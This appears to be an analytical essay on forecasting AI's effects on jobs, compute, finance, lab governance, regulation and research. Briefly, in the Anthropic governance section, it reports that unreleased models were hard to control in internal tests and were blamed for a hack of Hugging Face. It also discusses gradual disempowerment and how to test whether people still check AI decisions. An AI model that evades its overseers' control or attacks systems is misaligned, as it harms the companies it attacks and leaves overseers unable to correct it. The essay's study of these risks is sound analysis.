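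Researchers also mean different things by adoption. Kauhanen and Rouvinen describe an American study by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum that counted firms as adopters if they advertised for people to integrate generative AI into the firm's work. Junior employment at those firms fell by 9% to 10% relative to other firms, mostly through slower hiring. A firm that recruits such specialists has probably gone further in adopting AI than one that encourages its accountants to try a chatbot, so this result and the Danish one could both be right.

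The way firms organise work is another possible cause, since juniors may be harder to train when everyone works from home. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment among recent graduates in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work. In the ADP data, however, the gap between AI-exposed and unexposed occupations remains after adjusting for remote work.

The unemployment figures are consistent with the payroll figures. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and became a sales manager is employed, but not in a highly exposed occupation. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%.

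### Students respond too

Students also seem to be acting on what they expect. Enrolment in American undergraduate and graduate computer science programmes has recently fallen. Press reports linked the drop to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. That is plausible, but enrolment figures can't show why students chose other subjects, and graduate programmes also depend on foreign students, whose numbers may fall for other reasons.

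Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite similar evidence from Switzerland. After ChatGPT appeared, young people there searched much less for apprenticeships in occupations that require strong language and cognitive skills. The number of contracts did not fall immediately, but the quality of applicants for highly exposed roles did.

The drop in enrolment came too late to explain the payroll figures up to June 2026, but it will complicate later ones. Many of the missing students would have graduated around 2029 or 2030, just as the period in Amodei's warning ends. There will then be fewer young programmers regardless of demand, and a simple headcount will make this look like displacement by AI. Pay should help researchers distinguish a shortage of graduates from displacement, because employers who compete for scarce graduates have to offer more. So far, starting pay for young workers in the ADP data shows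 no obvious relationship with exposure to AI.

### A revised forecast for office jobs

Of the two forecasts in Amodei's warning, unemployment of 10% to 20% is much less likely to come true. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. If half of those jobs disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, fewer than 3% of all workers would become unemployed. This is a rough estimate, because some older people also hold entry-level jobs. But that much unemployment would almost certainly require many experienced workers to lose their jobs, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10% up to June 2026.

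The forecast about entry-level jobs is closer to the evidence. The shortfall grew by four percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026, and at that pace it would reach about 36% by June 2030. AI probably accounts for less of the present shortfall than this calculation assumes. But AI is improving quickly, so the pace may increase.

A conditional forecast could estimate the probability that the shortfall will reach 50% by June 2030. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that employers keep trimming graduate recruitment gradually, a 0.25 probability that most large ones stop recruiting for exposed work, and a 0.15 probability that hiring recovers. If the chances of a 50% shortfall in these three cases are 0.1, 0.7 and 0, the total is about 0.24. These figures are again rough judgements. The result depends mostly on how likely large employers are to stop recruiting, so their published plans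 for graduate intakes would be a useful sign.

### When an institutional explanation is only an excuse

Looking at institutions improved the mammography forecast more than any other. A forecaster who knew only about the 44% saving in Sweden would have expected something similar in the United States. Asking how many radiologists read each image is enough to correct that expectation, and anyone could have asked before the trial began.

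The gain is less certain for office jobs. The payroll data fit the expectation that firms would cut hiring before they dismissed anyone. But hiring and departures have slowed across the American labour market since 2022, for workers of all ages and in occupations both exposed and unexposed to AI. Such a slowdown hurts people looking for a first job most, even if AI plays no part in it.

An analyst could have used labour law to explain either outcome in Finland, by saying that strict rules had protected young workers or, if those workers had lost ground, that the same rules had made employers afraid to hire beginners. To test the explanation, a forecaster would have to rank several countries by the strictness of their rules and say in advance which should show the larger decline.

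Liability could also be an excuse for failed forecasts about radiology, because radiologists would have kept their jobs whether the software was weak or the lawyers were cautious. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing hospitals that use equally accurate software under different rules. If hospitals that pay radiologists a salary let AI take over more of the reading than hospitals that pay per image, the method of payment affects how much AI is used.

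Humlum and Vestergaard's explanation carries a similar risk. They argue that employers are absorbing AI by reorganising tasks, and that such changes come well before any effect on pay or hours. Their survey supports the first claim, since most users who save time use that time for other work. But the second claim gives no date, so it could explain a lack of effects indefinitely. A dated forecast could be tested, such as one that pay or hours at Danish workplaces that adopt AI will have diverged from those elsewhere by more than 2% by December 2028.

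## How do investors, laboratories and governments change forecasts about the pace of AI?

The mammogram forecast took capability for granted, and the legal document forecast gave it a single probability, as if it depended only on engineers. But a more capable model usually needs more computing power, so investors have to pay for the chips, local governments have to permit the data centres, and a company has to decide to train the model and then release it. A forecaster who extends a line on a graph of past progress assumes that investors, governments and companies will all keep doing this.

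### What a trend line assumes

The best-known graph of this kind comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The graph tracks the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Forecasts that extend this trend depend heavily on the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, calculates that agents would manage month-long tasks only 0.6 years later if the true horizon were half the measured one, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

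Companies' use of computing power, or compute, also grew exponentially in those years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if that growth slowed. They assume that the time horizon depends on the compute used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute too. Combined with the steady growth of both quantities since 2019, these assumptions give a simple rule:

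growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

Here c is a constant estimated from past data. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. An agent that can do eight-hour tasks needs just over four doublings to reach 160 hours, roughly a working month. That takes about 30 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and about 60 months if it doubles every fourteen.

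Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. Agents that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. OpenAI's spending still rises each year in these projections, but more slowly, so neither delay requires a financial crisis.

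The evidence for the rule is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes trained by the same methods. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. In its original paper, METR expected companies to make up for part of a compute shortage by investing more in algorithms. The rule doesn't allow for this, or for AI speeding up AI research without extra chips. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The dates above are therefore probably too late, and progress may depend less closely on compute than it did.

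### Where the money comes from

Investors finance cloud companies such as Microsoft, which build data centres, fill them largely with Nvidia's chips and rent them to AI laboratories. The laboratories pay the rent with customers' fees and money from their own investors. Xinhua reported that Nvidia announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on 17 November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, with about 93% of it coming from data centres.

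Anthropic's filing for its stock market flotation lists $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably by counting more kinds of contract, and its cash at $131 billion. The flotation in November, reportedly the largest on record, raised another $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Even if all of that went to Anthropic and none to selling shareholders, the company's cash would cover only about half the cost of the leases, so it needs customers to keep paying or investors to provide more.

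*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes how cloud companies invest in the firms they supply, as Microsoft has in OpenAI. Part of such an investment can return to the cloud company as rent, so its sales are weaker evidence of demand from outside the industry. A loss of confidence could also hurt several of these companies at once, so a forecaster should not treat their failures as independent.

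Investors' confidence did fall that autumn. The Nasdaq index dropped 5.5% on 5 November, and an index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Nvidia nevertheless announced on 17 November that its revenue had doubled, and Anthropic went public two days later.

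These facts are compatible, because Nvidia's revenue reflects orders that customers placed earlier, while share prices reflect what investors expect in later years. A fall in shares would therefore affect capability only after a delay, perhaps of a year or more. Raising money would cost cloud companies more, so they would order fewer chips for future data centres. Laboratories would then have less new compute to rent, and their models would improve more slowly. A loss of finance would be more likely to flatten the trend than to reverse it, because existing models would still work and compute would keep growing a little even on a fixed budget, as long as chips became cheaper.

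### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states. By CNBC's count, they sided against data centres in nearly all of them, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. In *"Predicted" Author Mona Sloane on AI's Vision for Society* (2026), the sociologist Mona Sloane welcomes such disputes because they have shifted public discussion from a supposedly inevitable AGI to buildings that a community can contest.

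The votes are weak evidence of national opinion, because measures reach the ballot in places where people already object. Their effect on the pace of AI is also uncertain. A company that one town turns away can apply to another, so a few refusals mainly change where data centres go. Refusals would slow AI down if sites with enough electricity became scarce, or if state legislatures imposed similar limits. The time between a company's application and its data centre's opening would be a better sign of a slowdown than the number of votes the company loses.

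### Who can hold back a model

A laboratory with enough chips can still decide not to train a model or not to release it. Anthropic's rules on who can make that decision are unusually well documented, because a company must describe them before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists five classes of stock. Only one was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

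| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public | One per share |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters only |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one share | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

The Trust's trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or replace the Trust's directors, so they can't directly force the company to release a model. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to protect them from outside shareholders. But the structure protects leaders equally whether they want to release a model or hold it back.

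Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. According to loops (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the Trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats before Anthropic went public, but had left one empty. The board therefore had three directors on each side, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

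On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Investors did not obviously object. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though they might have risen for other reasons.

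Six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. People who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, but OpenAI confirmed that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic confirmed that it might "slow down or hold back". Anthropic added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

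A forecast that a model will exist by some date is therefore different from a forecast that the public will have it, and some social effects require only that the model exists. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can use the result without having the model. Mills also blames unreleased models for a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Other effects require wide access. For example, an accountancy firm will not hire fewer graduates because of a model that only Anthropic's staff can use, unless Anthropic sells accounting services itself.

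Whether a forecast about public access to AI is correct also depends on who counts as "the public." The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. A forecast that the public would have access to those models could have been correct only for Americans.

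### What the laws require

Three American states have passed laws on the developers of the most advanced models, and Amodei has proposed a federal one.

| Measure | Main requirements | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | None directly |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | None directly |
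| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Possible, if an audit goes badly |
| Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | Risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a waiting period, power to block models | Direct |

The state laws mainly require disclosure, and they do not make a company wait or ask permission before it trains a model. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is trivial for a company with $131 billion in cash. Disclosure could still slow a company indirectly, for example if a critical audit led customers to leave or a legislature to act.

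*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further by proposing a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. The company could still sell the model in the meantime. The wait would delay later models, whereas the power to block could also delay the public's access to the current one.

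In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated the effects with a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it continued throughout, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and come from a group that expects AI to accelerate its own development.

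In the same model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a delay can erase much of one company's lead while hardly affecting when somebody builds the system.

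Anthropic's 14-day wait is also less dependable than a law, because the company can drop it if it becomes too costly. The wait may also lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei had warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom". Dave Karpf agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when Anthropic is winning the race. He thinks regulation can change which uses of a technology are profitable. Amodei does want legislation, and according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), he wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed.

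### How forecasts affect the race

Forecasts of rapid progress can also help cause it, as Fisher and Severini warn about AGI. A company's leaders may see some point in holding back if they think AGI will arrive only if they and their rivals build it. But if they think somebody will build it regardless, they hurry, because holding back would only let a rival win. Rivals who see them hurrying then become more certain that AGI is coming.

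Amodei's essay contains both ideas. He writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", which is almost the opposite of determinism. But he also calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. A pause may be infeasible, but every company that believes this and carries on makes it more likely to be true. Lifland would prefer the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. We will have little evidence about whether such a negotiation would work until somebody attempts one.

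Investors' beliefs matter in a similar way. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Investors who trust the trend in AI pay for the compute that continues it, and if enough of them lost faith, the trend would probably slow. The smooth line on METR's graph is therefore partly a result of investors' confidence, though their spending wouldn't sustain the trend if extra compute didn't improve the models.

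Vertesi and colleagues argue that even critics can strengthen the industry's story. They describe many debates about AI as "decoys" that draw attention away from "the Project of AI", their term for the effort by investors and companies to build AI and gather wealth and power around it. People who argue about when AGI will arrive have usually accepted that it will, and companies can postpone the date without giving up the promise. Supporters can present a setback, such as a delayed data centre, as a reason to invest more. Warnings that AI could kill everyone can support a company's claim that it is the right one to develop the technology safely.

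This argument is plausible, and the rise in Anthropic's shares on the day Amodei warned of a "most treacherous stretch" would fit it. But Vertesi and colleagues do not measure whether criticism attracts investment. They also count much of the debate about safety and regulation among the decoys, so almost any criticism of the technology could seem to help the industry. They accept, however, that critics can challenge the networks of money and power directly. Researchers could test the argument by comparing funding after warnings about superintelligence with funding after campaigns against particular data centres or lenders. If the local votes in November 2026 reduce data-centre construction, criticism of the second kind will have weakened the industry.

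### A trend forecast rewritten

If METR's original trend holds, AI agents will complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by 2029. Since progress has sped up, suppose a forecaster who extends the trend gives a probability of 0.8 that this happens by the end of 2028. A conditional version of this forecast would contain two claims about that date: that an American company has such a model, and that any paying customer in the United States can use it. The figures below are rough judgements.

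| Course taken by the end of 2028 | Probability | Chance the model exists | Chance of public access if it exists | Exists | Public has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal limit, and compute keeps growing at more than half its recent rate | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.264 |
| No federal limit, but compute growth falls to half or less | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.070 |
| A federal law imposes waiting periods or lets officials block models | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.056 |
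| Total | 1 | | | 0.68 | 0.39 |

In the second row, the chance that the model exists is no lower, because companies have already signed leases that would keep new compute arriving for a while. Public access is more likely there because a laboratory short of money has more reason to sell its best model. In the third row, waiting periods would probably delay the model by months rather than years, but officials might block its release.

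The first claim, that the model exists, gets 0.68, not far below the trend forecaster's 0.8. The second, that the public has access to it, gets 0.39, so reading the 0.8 as a forecast of what employers will be able to buy would give a figure about twice too high. The two claims also depend on different institutions. If investors lost confidence and 0.2 of the probability moved from the first row to the second, the chance that the model exists would fall to 0.60 and the chance of public access to 0.35. If laboratories instead became much more reluctant to release their best models, and the 0.6 in the first row fell to 0.2, the chance of public access would fall to about 0.21, while the chance that the model exists would stay at 0.68.

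A forecast about jobs would therefore benefit more from knowing whether Anthropic resumes general releases than whether chip shares recover. Orders for new chips are the better sign for forecasting what laboratories can do internally. Outsiders will struggle to check forecasts of internal capabilities unless companies let evaluators test unreleased models and publish the results, so the disclosure rules could help forecasters even if they cause no delays.

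## When could AI's capabilities decide the outcome whatever institutions do?

Taking institutions into account lowered most of the forecasts revised so far, because a court, an insurer or a laboratory might refuse to do what the technology makes possible. A determinist can reply that refusing only delays an effect, since anyone who refuses may lose to a rival who doesn't. Some effects may not need anyone's agreement, and AI may come to make the decisions now made by the people who could refuse. In all these cases, a forecaster who studies institutions would be studying obstacles that won't last or don't matter.

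### How competition could determine the outcome

Allan Dafoe, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite on competition, gave determinism a mechanism in 2015. He called it "military-economic adaptationism", and the argument runs in four steps:

1. States differ in their technologies and in how they organise the people who use them.
2. Some of these combinations produce more wealth or military power than others.
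3. States with stronger combinations outgrow their neighbours, conquer them or frighten them into copying.
4. After enough time, the states that remain resemble one another in whatever wins wars and makes money, although no government chose that result.

The same reasoning applies to firms, with bankruptcy in place of conquest. Dafoe can accept that people make choices, as long as he can show that choices which weaken a state or a firm tend not to last.

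Dafoe also thought that social shaping and determinism could each be right at a different scale. Suppose firms that use a new technology produce 10% of an industry's output, and their output grows 2% a year relative to their rivals'. After five years their share will be about 11%, and a researcher who studies the industry will mostly notice habits, office politics and local choices. After 200 years it will be about 85%. Barley watched two radiology departments for about a year, and neither hospital's survival depended on who operated the scanner. He could be right about both departments without having learnt much about how medicine changes in the long run. Many forecasters expect AI to give its users an unusually large advantage. If the advantage were 20% a year, the share would reach about 81% in 20 years.

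This argument from competition is much better than Kurzweil's because it explains why organisations would act. But competition affects only what helps somebody win. Britain and the United States both adopted television, yet a licence fee funded the BBC while advertising funded American stations, and both arrangements lasted for decades. Someone reasoning from competition could have predicted that both countries would have television, but not who would control it.

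The size of the advantage can also depend on institutions. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, studied electricity's effect on militaries and concluded that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a robust industrial base. An army with excellent AI models might gain little if its country had few firms able to build them into equipment.

Rules also determine what counts as winning. A hospital that let software read mammograms alone might have lower costs, but under present American law it would face legal trouble before it could take patients from its rivals. Unless the law changes, hospitals therefore compete to make the best use of software within it. No higher authority can stop a country from arming itself, so Dafoe's theory is more convincing about weapons than about hospitals.

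### "The future of AI is already written"

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) takes determinism much further. It argues that physical limits and economic incentives have already settled which technologies people will develop and in roughly what order. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy.

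Inventors often arrive at the same idea independently at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult each discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Separate civilisations also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies.

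Simultaneous invention is weak evidence about a technology's effects. Somebody would almost certainly have patented a telephone in the 1870s, but most telephone service later came from a private company in the United States and from the Post Office in Britain.

The Aztecs are also an awkward example. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that they put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago notes that people can push a wheelbarrow. The case counts against the claim that societies always find the most efficient method, but less against Dafoe, because the Aztecs had no neighbours with carts to compete against. A determinist might say that premodern societies are too unlike ours to be evidence, though Barnett and colleagues could hardly do so after choosing the Aztecs as an example. *No True Scotland*,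 an essay on which historical cases should count, examines several ways of excluding such societies and finds none defensible.

Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim when they discuss restrictions. Countries could limit nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, and could leave human cloning alone because any advantage would take decades to appear. They argue that restrictions fail when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They expect AI that replaces workers to be equally hard to restrict, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once, while a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person to use it in each room.

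Drago calls this unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always say afterwards that a technology nobody developed can't have offered a decisive advantage. That is a little unfair, because anyone can judge beforehand whether a technology has close substitutes and how soon it would make money. But substitutes can change, as when governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal, and Drago thinks investors could do the same for AI that helps people work. Barnett and colleagues also give no date for full automation, so nobody could prove them wrong for a very long time.

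Nuclear weapons, the determinists' main example, fit the theory only partly. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not, partly because of a treaty and partly because the United States had promised to defend those countries. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and did not lose the Cold War as a result, even though the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. A determinist can fairly answer that the United States still had nuclear weapons as a substitute.

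The forecast that somebody would build the bomb was thus a good one, unlike the forecast that everybody would have to. Which kind of forecast matters for AI depends on the effect. One company's uncontrollable AI might harm the whole world, but mass unemployment requires most employers to adopt the technology.

Kulveit objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore how collective decision-making could improve. He concedes that humanity is not very well coordinated now, but it may become more so, and a civilisation that could act deliberately could also choose among technologies. Anyone who claims the future is fixed has to rule out that possibility.

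The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago compares this to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. The invitation doesn't really contradict the essay, because Barnett and colleagues say that people can hasten the outcome. But if people can bring full automation forward or delay it by thirty years, which is most of a working life, forecasters can't treat the date as a minor detail.

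### AI that acts inside institutions

The method of tracing institutions depends on people who can refuse. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems have become a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. These systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and carry out trades with very little human involvement. The claim is about what the systems do and does not require them to be conscious, just as a company does not need a mind of its own to sign a contract.

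If this is right, a forecaster could be misled by a list of institutions that looks correct. The forecaster might write down "insurer" and estimate how cautious its underwriters are, even though the insurer's AI now decides which risks to cover. A court, an insurer and a law firm that all use the same company's model might also give the same answer, so the forecaster could no longer treat them as separate obstacles. Gradual disempowerment could happen this way without any institution closing or changing its name.

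But software can make decisions without having power over them. A bank chooses the criteria its software uses to reject applicants, and it can change them or go back to using loan officers, just as Kentucky's judges went back to their old habits. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe their argument as largely conceptual, and showing that people had lost the ability to refuse would require measurements.

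Usage figures alone aren't enough to tell whether officials or an AI are making the decisions. If officials accept 98% of the AI's recommendations, they may have stopped checking, or the AI may be right 98% of the time. An agency could find out by planting 100 plainly wrong recommendations among the real ones. If officials reject 90 of them, they are still deciding, but if they reject only five, the AI is deciding, whatever the rules say. The agency could also switch the system off for a week to see whether the office can work without it. If it can't, it has lost much of its power to refuse the system. An institution that never changes its supplier, even when a better or cheaper model is available, may also have lost some of that power.

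### Proofs and the people who write them

Mathematics is a good test of effects that need few institutions. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks. He and Claude proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which implies the original. The proof fills about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It passed when members of the Lean community compiled it independently, but no one has yet had time to understand it.

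Anthropic had to pay for the computing and let Alpöge announce the result, but no journal, university or funding council had to agree before the theorem was proved. Some consequences also follow without any institution's agreement. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long a computer needs to solve certain logic problems. Many other results that had rested on the assumption immediately lost its support, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

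People still have to decide who deserves credit. OpenAI also produced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a central theory of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

The effect on careers is less direct. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) anonymously surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at almost 60 institutions. About 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post. DeepTech reports that more than half of those who used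 AI in their research disliked using it, but over 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, mostly because they feared falling behind in publishing.

Worried people may have been more likely to answer the survey, and some who said they might leave may stay. But almost everyone replied before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, so a later survey might find more pessimism. The subtitle of *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) calls the result "what a dying field looks like", but 268 answers about intentions are weak evidence for that conclusion.

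Universities employ mathematicians largely to teach, and the number of posts depends on enrolment and budgets, so AI can't eliminate those posts just by proving theorems. But it does undermine the way universities choose between candidates, because they judge them mainly by their papers. Hiring committees could go on counting papers, which would favour whoever can afford the best AI. They could instead reward teaching, the choice of good problems, or the ability to explain a 17-million-line proof. Woodruff and her co-authors evidently think institutions have some influence, since they ask senior mathematicians and university administrators to use their authority.

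Universities can do less about motivation. More than three-quarters of respondents said that the speed of AI was wearing down their enthusiasm for research, and if AI proves the Riemann hypothesis, a university can't restore a student's chance of being first. It is hard to tell how much of this discouragement is about jobs. In *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, Hagen (2026) asks mathematicians about their place in the research community and the economy, as well as their views on AI. If professors with permanent posts were as discouraged as postdoctoral researchers, job insecurity would probably not be the main cause. Hagen warns that the questionnaire isn't rigorous, so it could only suggest an answer.

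### An attack on lattice cryptography

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers presenting results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes an attack in which a quantum computer could solve certain lattice problems in far fewer steps than cryptographers had expected.

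The Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards based on lattices. The group expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to codes that resist quantum computers. On 3 December the American standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

NIST's confidence has no effect on whether the attack works. To do harm, though, someone would need a better attack and a quantum computer large enough to run it, which a government or company would have to pay for. Defence depends on many more organisations, none of whose permission an attacker needs. Standards agencies have to approve new codes, software companies have to write them into products, and banks and ministries have to install them.

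A forecast based on capability alone is therefore more reasonable for the attack than for the defence. If a later attack broke the standards, a state with the right machine and a store of other people's encrypted messages could read those messages, and no new rule could make them secret again.

### Research inside one company

AI may also speed up its own development inside a single company, as it does in *AI 2027*. METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining this at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports their findings, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

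METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before applies only to well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It also reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. AP (2026) omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks, reporting only that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

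OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) that its agents completed without help 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks they received in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

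Tasks that AI can't yet do limit the total gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose coding once took 40% of the time in a research project and now takes an eighth as long, while everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes 65% of the original time (60% + 5%), so it goes only about 1.5 times as fast.

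The long-term effect depends on whether the acceleration compounds. If Anthropic works at twice its old pace for four years, it will make eight years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace also doubles every year, it will make 2 + 4 + 8 + 16, or 30 years' worth. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation of compounding growth implies superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress isn't enough to show whether the acceleration is compounding, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

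This is the most serious challenge to a method that looks for many institutions, because it involves so few. Those few still matter. Investors pay for the chips, and OpenAI said in a September report that people there still set research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". But a forecaster can rely on averages when estimating what thousands of hospitals will do, while a forecast about one company may depend on a handful of directors. Fewer institutions can therefore make the outcome harder to predict, unless competition leaves the directors no choice. A legal waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would involve at least one more institution.

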